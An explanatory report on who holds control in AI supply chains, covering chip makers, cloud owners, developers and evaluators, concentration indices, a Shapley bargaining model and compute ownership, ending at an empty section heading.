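# Who Holds Control in Decentralised Networks of AI Developers and Evaluators

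## The actors, the resources they hold, and how concentration is measured

Producing an advanced AI system takes a network of organisations. One company designs the chips and another manufactures them. Cloud companies rent the chips out, developers train models on them, and separate bodies write the tests the public uses to compare the models. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, ran an automated search over public documents, mainly news reports, press releases and company blogs, and used more than 13,000 of them to map about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, own or regulate one another.

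People often call this kind of network decentralised because no single body runs all of it. The word also suggests that power is spread out, but this needs separate evidence. An organisation may belong to the network and supply something useful to it, yet have no say over what anyone builds. Control here means being able to decide or refuse, and who can do so may differ across the network.

### Who takes part

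The supply chain starts with chip makers such as Nvidia, the American company whose processors most developers train on. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Cloud owners such as Amazon Web Services buy chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the computing time. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, train models whose capabilities are near the best available. Like most of its rivals, OpenAI sells access to its leading models over the internet and keeps the models themselves private.

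Open-weight developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is one such developer. Developers can store these files on model hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets from a very large number of contributors.

The other actors judge the models or the companies that make them. Benchmark makers write standard tests, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI series of puzzles. Evaluators test a model or a developer's safety practice and report what they find. METR, an American non-profit, is among the best known. Auditors check whether a company's claims or conduct meet a stated standard. Schellman, an American compliance firm, certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems.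 Government testers, such as those at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, do much the same work as evaluators.

There are few evaluators and government testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, alongside a handful of public agencies. According to the paper, they mostly have no deeper access than the public and depend on the companies' goodwill. It also describes a mature system of audits as still to be built.

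One organisation may fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns a cloud and trains frontier models. It has 1,345 links in the map by Cen and colleagues, the most of any organisation, ahead of Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That ranking needs some caution because the search began from 36 large model providers, so the map is densest around them and the companies that deal with them.

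### What they hold

Four resources matter most. One is compute, which means chips and the buildings and electricity that keep them running. Whoever holds compute can train a model or let others do so, setting the price and the order in which they are served. An hour on a chip can go to only one customer, so the owner rations access during shortages.

Data are different because they can be copied at almost no cost. Whoever holds good data can use them to train, adapt and test models, but keeps that advantage only by refusing to share them.

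The most limited form of model access is typing questions into a public product. Sending automated queries also lets a person build a product on the model, holding the weights lets them modify it, and inspecting unreleased versions and training records inside the company lets them check what the developer says about it. The party that grants access sets the conditions and can often withdraw it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that an application built around the quirks of one model may be costly to move to another, so a customer's dependence tends to grow with use.

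Decision authority is the right to decide how the other three resources are used, including whether a training run starts, a model ships or a report is published. It comes from ownership, a contract or a statute, and is not sold by the unit. A government agency may have it without owning any chips, while a hospital whose records help train a model may have authority only over those records.

Control is the ability to decide how a resource is used, or to block its use. Influence is the ability to affect a decision without being able to make or block it. A benchmark maker can strongly influence developers, because they care about the scores that customers read, but it cannot stop them from releasing a model. An evaluator has influence if its findings persuade a company to postpone a release, and control if the company needs its approval to release.

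A decision right is a formal entitlement, in law, in a contract or in an organisation's own rules, to make or block a particular decision. Rights and control usually go together, but an actor can have one without the other. An open-weight developer may publish a model under a licence that forbids certain uses, which gives it the right to object to them, but it can do little to stop someone who has already downloaded the files. A chip maker usually has no right to decide what its customers train, but it can prevent the training by declining their orders if nobody else can fill them.

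### Many participants, many locations, many deciders

"Decentralised" can mean that a network has many participants, that its parts sit in many places, or that many parties can make or block decisions. Any of these can hold without the others. A company that trains one model across five data centres has many locations but one decision-maker. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (Kersic and Turkanovic, 2024) observes that distributed AI in general remains heavily centralised so long as a single entity owns the machines and runs the coordination. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) observes that the computers that keep a cryptocurrency's records may have many operators and still sit in one data centre.

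The meanings of "decentralised" are most confused in federated learning, a method for training a model on data that their owners will not hand over. A central server sends the current model to each participant, perhaps a hospital or a phone, which trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. The server combines the changes into a new model and starts the next round. Machine-learning researchers commonly call this decentralised because the data stay where they are. Szeląg and colleagues point out that in Paul Baran's typology of communication networks, this arrangement is a star with the server at its centre, the standard picture of a centralised system.

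Both descriptions are partly right. Many owners control the data, since each can withhold its own, but a single party decides how their changes are combined. For this reason, Singh, Lu and colleagues treat data, computation and coordination as separate things to decentralise in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*. They object that the central orchestrator in federated learning concentrates control of access in a few entities.

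Szeląg and colleagues propose that anyone who calls a system decentralised should say what is decentralised and in what respect. The analyst names a *subject*, such as data or model training, and an *anchor*, such as ownership or authority, then counts how many instances of the subject exist, how many nodes hold them, and how many separate centres of ownership or authority they fall under. Only the number of centres determines whether the subject is decentralised. In federated learning, for example, the data are decentralised with respect to ownership, while the aggregation step is centralised with respect to authority. Each assessment covers a single moment, so a system whose set-up and running phases have different structures gets two assessments.

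This scheme adds clarity, but the analyst still has to identify the centres by judging whether, in practice, two subsidiaries are one owner or a contract gives one party the final say. A mistake in either judgement makes the count wrong.

Jean-Philippe Vergne, an organisation theorist at University College London, had split the word along another line in a 2020 article on digital platforms. Every organisation has to move information among its members and has to arrive at decisions, and each of the two can be concentrated or dispersed. Vergne calls an organisation *decentralised* when communication is dispersed and *distributed* when decision-making is. (Szeląg and colleagues, like many engineers, use "distributed" for placement in several locations, so the same word can mean quite different things in two papers.)

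The two dimensions combine to give four types of organisation. In an interview for IEEE Blockchain, Vergne classed Facebook as centralised but distributed, since middle managers take many of its decisions while information flows to the top. A decentralised autonomous organisation, which its members govern by voting with digital tokens, could be dispersed on both dimensions, but only if every member can see all the information and every token holder can vote on all decisions. Vergne warned that not all such organisations work this way. Open-weight developers come close to a third type, with dispersed information and concentrated decisions, because anyone can examine the model but only the company chooses what to train next.

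The Facebook case also shows a weakness in measuring concentration by counting decision-makers. Vergne's evidence for centralisation was that the chief executive could still personally decide whether to ban an account or flag a post. A manager whose decisions a superior can reverse at will has something closer to influence than control. A count of decision-makers therefore overstates how many people hold control unless it also accounts for who can overrule them.

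### Two indices and one example

Economists have several indices for how unevenly a group holds something, and two of them recur in work on AI. Suppose $n$ parties hold shares $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of a resource and the shares add up to 1. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 1 when one party holds everything and $1/n$ when $n$ parties hold equal shares. It is also the chance that two units of the resource drawn at random belong to the same holder. Its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same score.

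The Gini coefficient compares every party with every other:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |s_i - s_j|$$

It is 0 when all shares are equal and comes close to 1 when one party among very many holds everything.

If one firm has 55% of a market and nine others have 5% each, the HHI is $0.55^2 + 9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.3025 + 0.0225 = 0.325$. For the Gini, only the nine pairs that include the large firm differ in market share, each by 0.50. The double sum counts each pair twice, so $G = 9/20 = 0.45$.

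Now ninety small firms enter and share 1% of the market among them, while the old shares shrink in proportion.

| | Ten firms | One hundred firms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 55% | 54.45% |
| HHI | 0.325 | 0.319 |
| 1/HHI | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Gini | 0.45 | 0.93 |

The HHI has fallen very slightly, which indicates a little less concentration, but the Gini coefficient has risen from a level that indicates an unequal market to one that indicates an extremely unequal market.

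The entrants barely affect the HHI because it squares market shares. Each entrant has about 0.011% of the market, which squares to roughly one hundred-millionth, so all ninety together add about a millionth to the index. The HHI falls slightly only because the old shares shrink. The Gini is based on the differences between every pair of parties, and about 95% of the new total comes from pairs that include an entrant. Had the ninety arrived with no market share, the HHI would have stayed at exactly 0.325 and the Gini would have gone to 0.945. The Gini therefore depends heavily on who counts as a member of the group, which is often the analyst's choice, while the HHI depends mostly on the largest holders.

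The same split appears in real data. Cen and colleagues computed both indices for links between companies, defining a company's share as its fraction of all recorded relationships. Across 3,677 companies the Gini was 0.835. The HHI was only 0.020, equivalent to 51 equal companies, although about 72 times what perfect equality would give. Between December 2022 and June 2026 the number of companies grew, and both the Gini and 1/HHI trended upwards, which means the HHI fell. Cen and colleagues summarise the trend as rising concentration, which fits their Gini but not their HHI. A stream of newcomers with one or two partnerships each could produce this pattern, much as in the example. The shares count relationships, not money, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would look more concentrated.

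### Why the indices do not show who can block

Suppose ten parties each hold 10% of the votes in a consortium, so the HHI is 0.1 and the Gini is 0. If decisions need a simple majority, no party can block one alone. If they need unanimity, any party can. If they need a simple majority but the founding contract gives one party a veto, only that party can. Both indices are the same in all three cases because they depend only on the shares.

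Share-based measures also miss dependence on an outside supplier. Ten equal developers who all rent from the same cloud owner appear perfectly balanced in any table of developers, even though the cloud owner could halt every one of them. Szeląg and colleagues criticise share-based measures in general for recording what each party holds but leaving out the links on which the parties depend.

The Nakamoto coefficient, which Srinivasan and Lee proposed for cryptocurrencies in *Quantifying Decentralization*, comes somewhat closer. It is the smallest number of parties who together could take control of a system, normally by holding more than half of some part of it. For a whole system, they suggest using the lowest value found in any essential part, which suits a network where everything may depend on one layer. In the example of the ten firms, the coefficient is 1 both before and after the ninety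 entrants arrive. But it too is calculated from shares, and it assumes that a majority decides.

A supplier's position in the chain is more informative than its number of links. TSMC is not among the fifteen companies with the most links in the map by Cen and colleagues, but it comes first for the provision of goods and services when they rank companies with SpringRank, a score based on how far upstream each company sits as a supplier. SpringRank still reflects only who supplies whom. Whether TSMC could block its customers depends on whether they could buy from another supplier.

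## When more participants disperse control and when they move it

If ten developers who all rent from one cloud owner became forty, the owner could still halt all of them. That growth would not be *dispersal*, which is a change after which more parties can decide or block. A *layer* is one stage of the network, such as chips, data or benchmarks, and a *bottleneck* is a layer that everyone needs and few supply. *Reorganisation* is a change that adds participants in one layer while control becomes more concentrated in another.

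### The argument for dispersal

People who expect control to disperse argue that cheaper entry and open release give more people a say, because developers have to take them into account. When training or adapting a model becomes cheaper, companies and universities that could only buy from a big developer can build something themselves, and customers who dislike the big developer's terms can go elsewhere. Open release lets people run or alter a model without asking permission. It also lets more outsiders examine the model, so faults that the developer would rather not discuss are more likely to come out.

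Some supporters also argue that a decentralised system can draw on knowledge that a central designer would have to guess at. Nobody can know in advance the needs and purposes of everyone an AI system will serve, but people know a good deal about their own. This argument appears in *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*, from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and seminars for people who build AI.

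Whether many small contributors can produce something large depends on the work. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler set out the conditions in 2002, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates them for AI. Open collaboration can outdo both firms and markets when the work splits into modules, when the modules vary in size and some are very small, and when the results are easy to fit together. Free software is the standard example, and writing test questions or documenting a dataset seem to fit too. A single large training run fits badly unless somebody finds an efficient way to combine work from computers with many different owners.

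The argument doesn't require full openness. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) treats a free model as a link between a leading company and the firms that build on it. Many such models don't meet the definition of open source, which requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Firms can still learn from them, cut their costs and perhaps begin to catch up. Foster criticises the leading companies' power, but he thinks their competition for technological leadership gives them a lasting reason to release their technology.

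The argument that more participants disperse control is weakest in its last step, from taking part to having a say. A firm that builds on a free model gains a capability, and a reviewer who finds a fault gains some influence over the developer. Neither has control unless the developer needs something from them.

### The argument for reorganisation

A working AI product needs chips, data, a model, somewhere to run it and a way to reach customers. Making one of these free does not lower the price of the others and may well raise it. When models are free, for example, more people want hardware to run them on. Owners of the parts that stay scarce can then charge more and choose whom to serve, so control concentrates with them even as more participants join the part that has become cheap.

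David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West applied this argument to open AI in *Open (for Business)*. They write that AI relies on specialised and costly resources held by a few large technology companies, yet people make the same promises about it that they once made about open-source software (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Retraining a downloaded large model takes far more computing power than rebuilding an open-source program, which a programmer can do on a laptop. Widder and colleagues later argued, as Foster reports, that many claims of openness amount to "open washing", which makes a company look public-spirited and entrenches its power.

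Most of the evidence comes from older networks. In *Decentralization*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider (2019) collected cases from politics, the internet and cryptocurrency. Anyone can run an email server, yet most people use one of a few providers, such as Google, that offer a clean interface and storage. Git, a tool for tracking changes to software, lets every programmer keep a full copy of a project, yet programmers mostly use it through GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018 for $7.5 billion. Bitcoin's inventor promised a currency with no central authority, but at times so few operators have controlled so much of its computing power that one group might have been able to rewrite its ledger alone.

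Schneider concludes that decentralisation in one part of a system consistently coincides with centralisation in another, and that in many cases the centre only moved. His method can't support "consistently", because he surveyed cases that other writers had already found troubling and did not draw a sample. He also offers no theory of why this happens, which makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone who searches a large system for a centre will probably find one. The claim is testable only if someone predicts which layer will gain control.

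Galloway (2004), in *Protocol*, locates control in the shared technical rules. Computers can exchange messages only if they follow the same protocol, so a newcomer to the internet has to accept its rules even though nobody gives orders. Galloway finds two opposing principles in these rules. TCP/IP, the rules for moving data, lets any computer address any other as an equal. The domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as rhizome.org into numeric addresses, is a tree. A few root servers direct a query for rhizome.org to the machine in charge of "org", which directs it to the next machine down, and each branch has complete power over the names below it. Galloway wrote that whoever controlled the root could make China vanish from the internet within a day. This slightly overstates the power of the root, because the machines would keep their numeric addresses and operators could agree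 on a different root, but it would cause a great deal of trouble in the meantime.

A small circle of engineers wrote the internet's protocols, and three of the twenty-five or so pioneers came from a single Los Angeles high school. They had great influence, but they could not stop anyone from using what they wrote. Whoever runs the root of the domain name system, by contrast, can delete an entry. Writing the shared rules seems to bring control only when the writer also runs a part that everybody has to use, or when switching to other rules is too difficult or expensive.

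Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, called the DNS its Achilles' heel in 1999 and thought the web too big for any one company to dominate. As Schneider observes, the DNS has rarely been a problem since, while a few platforms, telecoms companies and cloud providers have come to carry most of the traffic. Scarcity and the pull of large platforms explain this better than rule-writing does. Eugene Thacker's foreword to Galloway's book describes how a New York internet provider called The Thing lost its connection to the wider network in December 2002. Its supplier, Verio, cut it off after the chemical company Dow complained about a fake press release from activists whose site The Thing hosted, leaving some two hundred projects in limbo. The Thing was equal to every other machine under TCP/IP, but it depended on a single supplier for its connection.

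Companies sometimes give a technology away so that it becomes the standard. Galloway describes how JVC licensed its VHS video format to competitors and accepted thinner margins, while Sony kept Betamax to itself. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, helped by its longer tapes. A developer that releases its model may have the same aim. But the rivals who took up JVC's licence made and sold video recorders, so licensing also dispersed some control.

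The best answer to the reorganisation argument is that scarcity tends not to last. Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist of the 1840s, believed that concentrated industry would create an irresistible force for decentralisation from within. In modern terms, high profits at a bottleneck reward whoever manages to enter it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly others can enter the scarce layer, and that differs between a chip factory and a benchmark.

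### A bargaining model

A small model shows how much a scarce supplier gains from having more customers. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Suppose the players join one at a time. A player's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the total, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose there are $s$ suppliers and $m$ developers, and any one supplier and any one developer can together make a product worth 1. Extra players add no value.

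In every order exactly one player adds the full 1, namely whoever completes the first supplier-developer pair. If a developer arrives first, then nothing has any value until a supplier turns up, and that supplier completes the pair. If a supplier arrives first, a developer completes it. A supplier therefore collects the 1 exactly when the first arrival is a developer. All $m+s$ players are equally likely to arrive first, and $m$ of them are developers, so

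$$\text{suppliers' total} = \frac{m}{m+s}, \qquad \text{developers' total} = \frac{s}{m+s}.$$

Members of the same group split their total equally, because nothing distinguishes them.

| Suppliers | Developers | Suppliers' total | Each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 9 | 9/10 | 1/90 |
| 2 | 9 | 9/11 | 2/99 |
| 1 | 9, bargaining as one | 1/2 | 1/18 |

When eight more developers arrive, the single supplier's share rises from 1/2 to 9/10 without the supplier doing anything, while the HHI among developers falls from 1 to 1/9 if they are equal in size. Someone who measured only the developer layer would conclude that the network had become much more decentralised.

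Adding a second supplier lowers the suppliers' combined Shapley value only from 0.90 to 0.82, but it means that neither supplier can stop the product by refusing, as a lone supplier could, because the developers need only one of them. The Shapley value measures average bargaining strength and changes little when this veto disappears, so it is a guide to who gains and not a measure of control. If the two suppliers act together, they regain both the veto and the combined value of 0.90.

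Nine developers who bargain as one bring the single supplier's share back down to 1/2, and each then gets five times what it got alone. So a layer with fewer independent parties can hold more power. Schneider describes a close parallel in American "right to work" laws, which he says decentralised labour contracts and so protected the employer's single authority against the unions. For the same reason, he argues that people who want decentralisation should sometimes build their own centres, provided those centres are accountable.

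These figures depend on the developers competing for one prize. If each of the nine instead has a different product worth 1 and the supplier can serve them all, each developer splits its product's value evenly with the supplier, and newcomers take nothing from anyone. A shortage of capacity raises the supplier's share but can lower its income. If it can serve only one customer, the developers are rivals again and its share returns to 9/10, but its income falls from 4.5 to 0.9 because the total value falls from 9 to 1.

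Bargaining strength also depends on chip quality, and law can change it. If the second supplier's chips yield a product worth only half as much, the suppliers together get 0.86, of which the better supplier gets 0.65. With nine developers, a lone supplier and an authority that must license every product each get about 0.49, although the authority owns no chips. A legal duty to serve every customer at published prices would remove most of the supplier's strength.

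### What open access distributes

Bargaining strength concerns who gains from a product and leaves open who sets the rules for using it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) addresses this second question while defending an arrangement in which the developer keeps a model on its own computers and users reach it through an interface that the developer can monitor and restrict, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3. The obvious objection is that this centralises power in developers. Shevlane accepts that the developer holds power in this arrangement but doubts that releasing the model would pass that power to the public.

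His argument borrows from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who distinguished a *freedom* to do something from a *power* over what others may do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anybody else uses it. "Democratising AI" can therefore mean that many people can use the technology, or that its users can together influence how developers design and deploy it. Open release helps many people use the technology, but it may undercut their collective influence, because no group can make a rule that binds people who already have their own copies.

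Shevlane also questions whether the weak gain most from wide availability. In an analogy he calls crude, police officers benefit when handcuffs become common because the law lets them arrest people, but no one else gains the power to arrest. Likewise, an employee cannot use the company's AI surveillance system to monitor the boss.

The distinction between freedom and power is sound, but the freedom still matters. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep running it after the developer withdraws it from sale, which counts as control over that copy under the definition used here. Open release therefore lets each holder decide about their own copy but leaves no one able to decide for all copies at once. Keeping the model behind an interface preserves that ability but leaves it with the company. Shevlane recognises this and says that only a wider framework can distribute the power, with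 governments or independent bodies setting the standards for access. The handcuffs example shows only that wide availability can favour the strong. How often it does so with AI depends on the use, and he says just that there is no simple relationship.

### Many centres under common limits

Somebody would have to build those independent bodies. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers considers what they might look like, starting with a criticism of one popular proposal. Groups such as the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, want authority to pass to the communities that AI affects, and some activists want those communities to own small models for particular tasks. Chalmers asks who belongs to the community and who decides that, and he expects organised minorities to dominate the meetings. He also argues that communities without money or legal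 authority cannot pay for shared computers, write technical standards and settle disputes by voluntary agreement. He cites Marx's charge against the anarchist Proudhon that a new owner cannot decentralise production which itself requires centralisation, a nineteenth-century version of the reorganisation argument.

Chalmers's own proposal divides authority so that nobody has all of it. He draws on the American federalists, Tocqueville's account of America's many private associations, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations share out the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities. The tribunal provides base rules but does not replace the associations. Under a similar approach to AI,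 a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members think unsafe, an insurer could charge more to cover the use of those tools, and a procurement officer could decline to buy them. States or groups of states would handle a few matters, such as the security of frontier models' weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw sums this up as decentralisation with "explicit constitutional guardrails". The phrase suits a scheme that sets fixed limits on each body's authority and places a small set of common rules above them all.

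These bodies would have real control, since refusing to certify or buy a model blocks its use in one profession or one country. But the model still exists, and Chalmers says that no number of such arrangements can undo the concentration of frontier production.

Two readers' comments on the essay raise further doubts. One, on the Cosmos Institute's site, argues that a professional body pushes back only if its members can survive refusing, and that otherwise it will pass on what the companies want. The other points out that Ostrom's fishermen both used the fishery and wanted it to last, whereas taxi drivers with a veto over self-driving cars might call them unsafe to keep their jobs. Both objections are brief and offer no data, but they are reasonable.

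### Three tests for a layer

One can check whether a change has dispersed control by asking, at each layer, who can make decisions, who can block them and who can leave without losing much.

Deciding means being able to change the rules, not just comment on them. Garrido-Merchán bases this distinction on Ostrom's principle that most people affected by the rules can take part in modifying them. Neither a firm nor a regulator meets this principle by default, because owners set the rules in a firm and statute sets them under a regulator.

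One can test whether a party is able to block an activity by imagining that party gone and asking whether the activity could continue. Schneider reports that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar exercise of imagining the system cut in half and asking whether both halves would keep working.

The test of leaving comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished *exit*, going elsewhere, from *voice*, trying to change things from within. Schneider complains that enthusiasts for decentralisation care about exit and neglect voice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) puts more weight on exit, and proposes that users should be able to take their accumulated context from one AI provider to another, as they take a phone number between carriers. Exit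 also strengthens voice, because a company has more reason to listen to customers who can leave. How hard it is to leave matters more than the formal right to do so. Anyone may copy Bitcoin's software and start a rival currency, but the copy does not bring Bitcoin's users with it. In mid-2018 Bitcoin was worth $116 billion and its nearest competitor $49 billion.

The table gives the answers one would expect for each layer where no contract or statute changes them.

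| Layer | Who can decide | Who can block | Who can leave at low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Owners, who choose customers and prices | A supplier that customers cannot replace | Customers whose software also runs on a rival's chips |
| Pooled training | Whoever sets the terms of joining and combines the work | A contributor whose machines the run cannot spare | Contributors, who can disconnect |
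| Data | Whoever holds them, until a copy gets out | Holders of data that have no substitute | Developers with other sources |
| Models behind an interface | The developer | The developer | Customers who have not built around one model |
| Open weights | Each holder for its own copy; the developer for the next version | Nobody, for copies already out | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware |
| Benchmarks | The maker, over questions and scoring | The maker, over entry to its ranking but not over a release | Developers, if customers accept another test |
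| Evaluators' access | The developer | The developer | The developer, if other evaluators are available |
| Evaluators' funding | Whoever chooses and pays | A funder that the evaluator cannot replace | Evaluators with several funders |
| Law | Legislators and the agencies they empower | An agency that can refuse a licence | Companies that can do without that market |
| Training runs and releases | The developer's management | Anyone with a veto over management | Investors and staff with good alternatives |

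The table lists the developer in every column of the row on evaluators' access. Adding evaluators to that layer would not change this, and under the bargaining model it would make each one easier to replace.

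## Compute: who owns the chips and who rations them

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and each decides who gets it next. TSMC manufactures the leading chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which reserve factory capacity by ordering well ahead. Nvidia then chooses among its buyers. The largest are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets, which in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia has told investors that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who holds the world's AI chips, attributes about 21% of that revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google. These buyers pay less than the average customer, and Amazon and Google also design their own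 chips, so Nvidia has less power over them than over a small cloud company.

All the hyperscalers except Meta rent out some of their chips. A developer without chips signs a contract for several years of capacity, which its managers divide among research, training and inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025.

Evaluators are last in line for compute. An evaluator may need to put thousands of questions to a model, and if the weights are private, the model runs only on machines belonging to the developer or its cloud partners. The developer therefore controls how many queries the evaluator can run, whether it charges for them or gives them away. An evaluator testing an open-weight model can rent machines from any provider.

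| Step | Who allocates | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC | Orders placed in advance |
| Chip sales | Nvidia and other designers; governments, for some buyers | Purchase orders; export licences |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Long contracts, sometimes alongside an equity stake |
| Training run | The developer's managers | Internal budget |
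| Inference service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts its model | Prices and usage limits |
| Evaluator's tests | The developer, if the weights are private | Paid queries or free credits |

### Owners and users

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table combines ownership estimates, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and its underlying data, with estimates of what frontier developers use, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

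| Company | Owns (millions) | Its frontier developer uses (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.58 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | none |
| All Chinese companies | 1.0 | no estimate |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 |

The estimates are uncertain, especially for developers inside larger companies. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the lab may have used more than OpenAI. "Owns" is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centres and that lenders may hold others as collateral.

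Even so, the figures are enough to estimate a rough HHI. The squared shares of the five hyperscalers sum to about 0.125. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining 28% or so, but if no other holder is larger than Oracle, they add at most another 0.014. That puts the HHI between 0.12 and 0.14, equivalent to seven or eight companies with equal shares. The Nakamoto coefficient is 3, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own more than half. Chip design is more concentrated. Nvidia's chips supply more than half of the world's AI computing power and Google's TPUs about a fifth, so the HHI among designers is at least $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$.

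Ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated as the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while the Chinese share fell to about 5%.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent developers, together used 15–20% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts on Instagram.

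That spare capacity lets OpenAI and Anthropic grow faster than the chip industry, but it may not last. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share after $t$ years is $0.2 \times (4/3)^t$, which passes 80% in the fifth year. Epoch AI rightly calls this illustration naive, since nobody knows whether either growth rate will hold. But if something like it happens, chip factories will limit how fast everyone can grow, and only faster construction would relieve the shortage. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, of which OpenAI expects to account for about $50 billion. The hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% this year.

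### Landlords that are also rivals

Most companies that rent chips to an AI developer also compete with it. Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells Gemini, a rival to Anthropic's Claude. By May 2026 Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train its own model, Grok. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2.

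A cloud provider's power over Anthropic, like a chip maker's over its customers, comes from being able to refuse supply. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, so none of them would have a veto if they were interchangeable, as the simple bargaining model assumes, but they are not. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of Anthropic's total, and it runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Anthropic could survive without the campus but could not quickly replace it in a tight market. Amazon can therefore probably limit the size of Anthropic's next models but not stop Anthropic from making them.

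Shares can add formal rights to this practical power, but the size of the stake is a poor guide to those rights. Court filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or board observer. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, gave Microsoft first refusal on new compute, so OpenAI could take a contract elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to match it. Microsoft gave up this right when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of the for-profit company and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion more of its cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

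Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI has no operational control over the machines that do this, so those customers depend on Microsoft for capacity. The machines may provide a quarter as much compute as OpenAI itself uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from this service after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

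Competition authorities have reviewed these deals and mostly let them stand. In March 2025 the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Under British merger law, the authority can review a deal when an investor moves from "material influence" over a company to de facto control. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control.

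Two months earlier, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had reported on the same partnership and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained different mixes of equity, revenue shares, consultation rights and exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give a cloud company sensitive information about a rival. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped build a successful start-up and had set off a wave of investment.

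The British merger test is whether an investor can steer a company. A cloud provider that owns no shares in an AI developer could still withhold computing capacity from it, and a merger authority would have nothing to review.

### The export licence

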